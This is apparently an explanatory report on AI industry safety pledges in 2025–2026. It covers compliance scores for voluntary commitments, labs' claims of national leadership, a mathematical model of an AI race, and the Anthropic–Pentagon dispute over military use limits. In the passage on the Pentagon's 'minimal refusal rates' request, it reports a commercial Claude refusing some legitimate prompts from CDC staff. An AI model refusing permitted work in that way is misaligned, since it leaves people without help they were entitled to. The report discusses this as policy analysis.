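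The government has done little to follow up on the agreement. Trump said that within days, after consulting the industry, he would name someone to oversee it, and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October, Clark (2026) reported in *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* that a body had been created to lead American AI efforts, which is a different job from checking whether six companies have kept their word. The president has also asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. But in early November, according to ABC News, the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies. Until it does, or the companies publish what their auditors find, outsiders will have to rely mostly on the companies' own announcements.

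### Have companies kept their promises?

The best evidence concerns the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as an extract from the original text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point if its own published documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, for 480 scores apiece. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

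The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The five companies that also signed the 2026 accord averaged 71% (xAI never signed the 2023 commitments). The frontier labs did better than the rest, but even the best of them gave no public evidence of keeping several of their promises.

Of the eight commitments, protecting model weights had the lowest score, at 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. But companies have good reason to keep security measures secret, and the promise made little sense for signatories that mostly don't build models, or for Meta, which at the time released the weights of its main models publicly. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators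 with public documents, so others could probably have disclosed more without making weights easier to steal.

Companies scored even lower on the part of the information-sharing commitment that covers sharing with government, averaging 12.5%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, because they had signed agreements that let CAISI test their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every kind of risk listed in the commitments. By contrast, every company reported on its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them.

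These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be more or less than what they did. Most of the commitments didn't require publication, so a company could have kept a promise in private and scored zero. Other parts of the method raised scores. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but many companies earned full marks because they made no image or audio models, so the promise didn't apply to them. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

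The scores also cannot show that the pledge caused good behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined in September 2023. The first group had slightly longer to act, but both had more than 15 months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. MIT Technology Review had earlier questioned the first seven companies and received replies from six. It found a similar pattern, with progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and on reports from outsiders.

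The main Seoul promise was to publish a framework, which is easier to check. By the best count, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by March 2025, when METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies. An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered only three, so most of these companies seem to have written theirs after the summit. This is better evidence that a pledge changed what companies did than anything in the 2023 record, and the deadline probably helped.

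The frameworks vary in substance. Nvidia and Cohere gave weight to risks in particular fields of use as well as to catastrophes, while xAI and Magic, a coding start-up, relied heavily on test scores. The three early policies all set conditions for halting development or deployment, but included only an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. The accord turns that intention into a promise for its six signatories.

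A lab can also publish a framework and then not follow it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google said it was fulfilling its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and the accusation had no formal consequence.

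### Do pledges lead to laws or replace them?

The most obvious advantage of a voluntary pledge is speed. The White House secured its first promises within months of GPT-4's release, while the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, more than four years after the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. Pledges also let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow one set of practices in countries with very different laws. The Seoul frameworks, for example, vary between companies, though this makes it harder to tell which company is being more careful.

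Later laws can also draw on pledges. The 2023 signatories said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* reports that California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories had promised to do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while more moderate ones became law. Legislators probably find it easier to require what leading companies already say they do, and companies find such a law harder to oppose.

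Critics answer that a pledge can reduce the pressure to pass a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise may give the impression of significant action when a company has changed nothing. This worry fits what happened on the day of the accord, when Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). But the administration had opposed new regulation long before September 2026, so the accord looks more like a result of that policy than its cause. The companies' conduct is also mixed evidence, because each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal legislation, but a company may support a law partly to shape it.

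In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed that year's commitments, President Biden went further with an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he introduced a voluntary review of models before release, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* described as a full circle completed in 17 months.

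The voluntary commitments outlasted the mandatory reporting because nobody cancelled them. It is hard to say how much they still mattered, since the Biden administration, the only body that had promised even to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, had left office. The scores by Wang and colleagues use evidence from before the change of government, so they can't show whether compliance slipped afterwards.

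Companies did better on their promise to share information with government. In 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the government's testers access to their models, and by 2026 three more companies had them. Unlike the other commitments, this one had signed agreements and an agency with staff behind it. That agency, CAISI, still had a reason to ask the companies for access even after its name and purpose changed.

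## How do promises of national leadership and democratic values affect safety commitments?

Besides their safety pledges, frontier labs have promised governments that they will keep the United States ahead of China and build AI that serves democracy. These promises oblige the labs to do very little. They matter for safety mainly because of two opposed arguments: that a lead for democracies would allow more time to make AI safe, and that talk of a race makes everyone less willing to take that time.

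### What OpenAI means by "democratic AI"

OpenAI (2025) explained democratic AI through three principles in a March 2025 letter advising the White House on its AI Action Plan. Markets should be free and competitive. Developers and users should be free to direct AI tools as they see fit, in exchange for following "common-sense" technical standards that keep AI safe. Governments should not use AI to amass power, control their citizens or threaten other states. When it launched OpenAI for Countries in May, OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles" and gave much the same examples.

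In these texts, "democratic" mostly describes how people and states use AI. None of the three principles requires a state to hold elections or describes a property that a tester could look for in a model. In the programme's security paper, the word has a third meaning, close to "American". OpenAI wrote there of promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI" and put maintaining its own technology leadership first among its aims.

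Only the second principle mentions safety, and OpenAI asked for little in its March letter that would enforce it. It proposed that companies work with federal testers "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that took part would get liability protection and an exemption from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year and warned that such a patchwork could undermine America's lead, partly because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. Although the proposal had some value for safety, since it included testing on secure federal premises and sharing classified intelligence about threats, OpenAI used national leadership to argue for fewer binding rules.

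Sam Altman used the word in another way a year later. In *Our principles* (2026), he wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes, "and not just made by AI labs". He also expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is the closest OpenAI's statements about democracy come to a safety commitment, but Altman didn't say what would start such a period or who could declare one. His appeal to democratic processes is also in tension with the 2025 letter, because elected state legislatures are democratic too. OpenAI could answer that Congress is as well, and it acknowledged in the letter that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

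### Leadership according to Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta

Amodei wrote his fullest statement on the subject under political pressure, after David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he replied that his company and the administration both wanted America to secure its lead in AI. Most of his evidence was work Anthropic already did for the government, including a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department. He wrote that there were "risks we will not take", but did not name any. The one costly policy he cited was Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, which restricts who can use a model but does not specify how safe the model must be.

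Amodei and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions about regulation from the same goal of American leadership in AI. Amodei answered the argument that state laws would hand China the lead by saying that the real danger was selling American chips to China. He supported SB 53, the California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* likewise presented transparency standards and strict export controls as crucial to American leadership. Chip controls do little harm to Anthropic's business, since it sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers. A lab's enthusiasm for national leadership is therefore a poor predictor of which safety rules it will accept, but it can help the lab politically. When Amodei went to Washington in December 2025 to repair relations with the White House, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair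 tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) identified winning the AI race as an area where he and Trump agreed.

Google appealed to democratic leadership while loosening its AI commitments. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" as they announced a revision of the company's AI principles. The revision dropped Google's earlier promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

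In his January 2025 essay *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote mainly about markets. He urged the government to help American AI spread abroad before Chinese AI did, and warned against heavy-handed regulation at home. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). These are opinions about what governments should do, and they set no standard that anyone could accuse the companies of breaking.

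### The Gulf deals

The labs' business with Gulf monarchies is a good test of whether their promises of democratic values exclude any partners. OpenAI's first partner under OpenAI for Countries was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties.

The deal is consistent with the scheme OpenAI had proposed in March 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to American AI. The top tier was for countries that commit to using AI in ways that "promote more freedoms for their citizens" and are unlikely to let chips leak to others. The middle tier was only for countries with a record of letting chips or American technology leak to China and its allies, and the bottom tier was for China and those allies. The scheme did not consider how a country chooses its government, so a monarchy could reach the top tier if it was friendly to Washington,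 guarded its chips and made the commitment on freedoms.

OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* prefers partners that share democratic values, but acknowledges that some important US allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For these countries, OpenAI will consider strategic interests alongside human rights, legal protections and the strength of local oversight. It also rules out mass domestic surveillance, and lethal decisions without proper human judgement, for every partner. These limits are firmer than anything else OpenAI has said about democracy, but they cover national security and policing, so an ordinary data centre or a national version of ChatGPT might fall outside them. OpenAI also says that public bodies, not the company, should oversee how governments use AI, but an absolute monarchy has few bodies that could do so independently.

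Like OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI have made deals in the Gulf. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati firm G42 in 2024, and in November 2025 xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a state-backed company. Anthropic has opposed putting large training clusters in the region but has taken money from it. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published, Amodei conceded that Gulf investment would probably enrich "dictators" but argued that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without the region's capital. When its promises of national leadership and democratic values conflicted, Anthropic compromised on democratic values to stay competitive.

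Defenders of the deals say that Gulf states will buy AI from someone, and that the seller should not be China. Sacks described winning the race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This is a reasonable argument for American influence, and perhaps for keeping chips secure, but it doesn't depend on democratic values. Tech Policy Press's *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI* questions OpenAI's claim that a close partnership with the US government is the best way to advance democratic AI. One of OpenAI's own principles is to stop governments from using AI to amass power, which it would find hard to enforce against a government it works with so closely.

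### The argument that a lead buys time

Amodei has argued in several essays that democracies should lead in AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he described an "entente strategy", in which a group of democracies scales up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. The group would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his hope that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage", because AI that speeds up AI research would let whoever is ahead when this begins pull further ahead.

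Dario Amodei connected a democratic lead in AI to safety most directly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay on research into how AI models work internally. He argued that if democracies are clearly ahead when very powerful AI approaches, they could use some of their lead to understand their models before going further. A country that is barely ahead, or behind, would not have that time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that once it is clear the US will win, it can offer China a deal on safety rules and non-proliferation that China will have reason to accept.

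The argument depends on the lead lasting. An article in Lawfare objects that knowledge about AI leaks easily, that competitors copy it rapidly, and that the race has no finish line. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage could wipe out any advantage. Chips are harder to copy than ideas, which is why Amodei emphasizes export controls so strongly. Still, OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", which, if true, left little of it to give up for safety.

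A bigger difficulty is that a national lead doesn't let any one company slow down without risking its own position. The closest competitor of an American lab is usually another American lab, so OpenAI could be a year ahead of every Chinese developer and still fall behind Anthropic by pausing for three months. The labs can use the national lead to slow down only if they do so together, which may require an agreement that competition law permits or a law like the one Amodei proposed in November 2026. In their statements about leadership, the companies don't say how large a lead would be enough or what they would do once they had it.

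A lead in AI is useful only to people who can control what they build. Amadori and colleagues identify this ability as the central assumption behind the view that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest. If nobody knows how to control such a system, arriving first brings the danger sooner. A lead would then help only if the leader stopped to solve the control problem.

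### The argument that race talk erodes safety

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that an actual AI race, or merely describing AI development as a race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. Talk of a race can have these effects even when the other side isn't racing, because people who believe they are in a race act accordingly and their rivals respond.

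Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the point in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. As quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he accepts that AI may at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he objects to the belief that the US and China are already racing for that advantage. An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors sets out the evidence. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Its latest five-year plan refers only to exploring paths towards general AI. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led race would probably require. Chinese investment is also much smaller. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

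This evidence shows clearly what China has published, but it is weaker evidence of what China's leaders intend. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that policy debates in Beijing are opaque, so scholars must infer intentions from public messages and successive drafts of rules. A Chinese programme aimed at superintelligence might not be public. But American policy has gone well beyond guarding against that possibility. The White House states on its AI website that America is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win it.

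Companies have used the race with China to argue against safety rules. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before release, would let China take the lead. Meta funded an advocacy group that ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive used the same argument against state AI laws. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Concern about competition with China also shortened the federal review window for new models.

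It is harder to show that these arguments changed the outcome. Talk of a race seems useful in Washington but not decisive. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. In 2025 lobbyists warned that China would gain the upper hand unless Congress suspended state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1.

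Promises of national leadership may also weaken people in China who favour AI safety. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for those in China arguing for safeguards. This is a single anecdote, but that kind of response would make an imagined race real.

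*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the psychology behind the argument. In this behavioural experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it also built up a private risk, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Unsafe choices could arise from a participant's early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not only from an appetite for risk. Participants had no safety staff, customers or courts to answer to, so the experiment shows how competitive pressure can affect people, but not how strongly it affects a lab.

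Scholars also disagree about what kind of contest the AI race is. Supporters of racing tend to treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view because racing also raises the danger to the racer. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the contest a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Trustworthy outside testers could give each side that confidence in a trust dilemma, provided both sides believed them, but they can do little about a prisoner's dilemma.

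### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model that helps show how the two arguments fit together. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with safety 0.4 has a 40% chance of succeeding and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

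Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival has two options:

- **Undercut.** To overtake the leader, the rival must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, so that is roughly what undercutting is worth.
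- **Yield.** The leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, and the rival gets 1 − *e* if it does. Yielding is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).

The rival gains by undercutting the leader when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the rival a reason to undercut it.

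| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's highest sustainable safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the model, Amodei's argument corresponds to a larger lead (*d*), and Ó hÉigeartaigh's to greater enmity (*e*). Both are right about the direction of the effect, since a larger lead reduces danger and greater enmity increases it. The danger depends on the ratio between them, so a policy that doubles both leaves the world as dangerous as before. Export controls could easily increase both, because they slow China's developers and also persuade Beijing that the US means to hold it down.

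The model leaves out government, but a safety law is easy to add. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and a law requires both teams to keep safety at 0.5 or above. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.7, because the rival would have to break the law to overtake it. If the law binds only the leader, the rival can win with safety just under 0.3, which is worse than the 0.4 the leader would have kept without any law. This is the labs' complaint about American rules that China doesn't share. But with a lead of 0.25 or more, the one-sided law would do no harm, since the rival would no longer gain by undercutting the leader's safety. On these assumptions, a comfortable national lead is a reason to accept domestic safety rules. Companies that say America is ahead, but that regulation would let its rivals catch up, must believe the lead is thin.

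Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. If both teams know all the capabilities, the chance averages about 83%, because teams that discover they are close together cut their precautions. With five fully informed teams, it rises to about 92%. A tester that publishes rankings of models' capabilities might therefore intensify a race, but keeping the rankings secret makes it harder for rivals to trust one another.

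These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate real probabilities. The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas labs release new models every few months and several can prosper at once. It also assumes every precaution slows a lab down, though some safety work improves the product. It leaves out lawsuits, customers and employees, all of which can punish a careless lab. It treats lead and enmity as fixed and independent, but a rival may become more hostile as the lead grows. Nobody can measure real leads precisely, so labs may act on guesses.

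### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Several labs have written a version of this reasoning into their safety frameworks, which allow them to weaken a safeguard, or not adopt it, because of what other developers do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has the most carefully limited clause. It allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

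In 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar provision. If a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its models would then add little to the risk. It would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser. It said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, even if no rival had done anything dangerous. That same month, Meta built a comparison with other models into its thresholds, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A capability that people could already get from a competitor's model might therefore not count.

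These clauses have a sensible rationale. If anyone can already use a rival's model to help make a weapon, a lab that withholds its own model prevents little harm and loses customers to the rival. But a second unsafe model can still add to the danger if it is easier to use or fails in different ways. Each lab would also be judging its rivals' safeguards from outside, with a commercial interest in finding them poor.

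If every lab followed OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, none could use the clause to take fewer precautions than the least careful developer. The "ratchet effect" that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others, would stop at that developer's level, which could be low. The Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky made no exception for what rivals do, but a company can revise its own thresholds in response to a competitor.

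Anthropic went further when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, apart from the exception in the footnote. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to Time, the company now promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

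The 2025 footnote treated a reckless rival as an exception that Anthropic would have to invoke. Under the 2026 text, Anthropic no longer has to keep its promise to delay if it is behind or level with its rivals. This is more honest about how a lab under competitive pressure is likely to behave, and it fits the argument that a lead gives a lab more time. But it makes the promise weakest in a close race, which is when the model predicts the fewest precautions.

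## What happens when a lab refuses the terms of a military contract?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. The government labelled the company a security risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and told defence contractors to cut their ties with it. OpenAI, Google and xAI signed agreements instead. A federal court has since ruled most of the government's measures unlawful, but another court has let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's models out of its own systems.

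### What the 2025 agreements require

DefenseScoop reported that by July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had agreements with all four labs, each worth up to $200 million. The public knew little about the terms until The Intercept sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

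The labs agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements also contain an information-sharing clause, under which the labs give the Pentagon access to their best language models, brief officials on what future models may do, and comment on its strategies for adopting AI. In return, they may receive test data, briefings on military operations and threats, and the department's plans for AI. The labs therefore help shape the Pentagon's plans while it is deciding how much to buy from them.

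The contracts also require the labs to forecast the risks of their own future models, which they are well placed to do because they see the models before anyone else. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that having labs make these forecasts creates a conflict of interest. In her view, their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on speculative dangers that suit the companies.

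Some ties between AI companies and the military are personal. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned several technology executives as officers, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta. They then had duties both to the military and to companies that might sell to it, although there is no public evidence that the commissions affected any contract.

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. The most disputed phrase in the papers is a call for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which appeared in an updated version of OpenAI's agreement, as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the released paper was only a draft. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. In another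 document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the paper with the clause was the signed contract, but withdrew this hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause, but by the company's account the Pentagon proposed it.

A government customer can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who presumably had legitimate reasons to ask. But refusals are the only kind of limit that works when nobody is checking how people use the model.

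### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's ultimatum

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Nobody in government treated these limits as a security problem at the time, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

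In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it objected mainly that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that the limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

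On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. As the judge later pointed out, Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and indispensable to it.

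Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence. He made the label formal on 3 March.

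The risk assessment behind the decision was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The department's regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael dated the memo 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision, and described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

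### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court on 9 March. The California court blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined on 8 April to pause the label it was reviewing. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military supply during a war. The two courts' final rulings also differed.

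| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless |
| Result | 27 August: label set aside | 25 September: label upheld, 2–1 |

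In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had abandoned most of its original case. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. After the company showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized them in the press. Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and that eight civilian agencies had broken the law by carrying out Trump's ban.

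The D.C. Circuit's majority took the worry about future versions seriously. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old one indefinitely. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that under the 2018 law, the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). An honest company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks could therefore be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered subversion and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government disliked.

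The two readings of the statutes are compatible because the laws define the risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court on the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it had refused a contract term, while Judge Lin held that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The timing can't show which court was right, since Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement. The form of the response favours Judge Lin's view, because an agency that only wanted a different supplier had no need to denounce "sanctimonious rhetoric" on social media or to forbid contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

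On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The wider bans, covering civilian agencies and contractors' other business, remain unlawful under the California ruling.

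### What OpenAI and Google accepted

A week before the deadline, it was uncertain whether the other labs would sign. A senior official said the administration was confident that two of them would accept "all lawful use" on both classified and unclassified networks, but people familiar with the talks thought this was much less clear, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI said only that classified work would need a new or modified agreement.

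OpenAI reached that agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Sam Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". Its public terms can be compared with those Anthropic had proposed.

| Subject | Anthropic's proposal, which the Pentagon rejected | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, according to OpenAI |
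| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons, according to OpenAI |
| Automated decisions | No separate limit | No high-stakes automated decisions, according to OpenAI |
| Company staff | Officials could ask Anthropic for exceptions, according to Michael | OpenAI engineers work alongside military users, including at combatant commands |
| Oversight | A usage policy | A "System Oversight" section, entirely redacted |

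By OpenAI's description, the Pentagon accepted from it much the same limits it had punished Anthropic for demanding, plus one more. Yet Canadian Lawyer reported that OpenAI and xAI had given in to the Pentagon's demands. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's clauses forbid only what law or military policy already forbids. The Pentagon would then keep every lawful use, and OpenAI could truthfully say that its contract rules out mass surveillance. This protection would be weaker than Anthropic's because it would shrink whenever the government loosened the policy or found a more permissive reading of the law. The redactions make it impossible to tell whether the contract works this way. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", but as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

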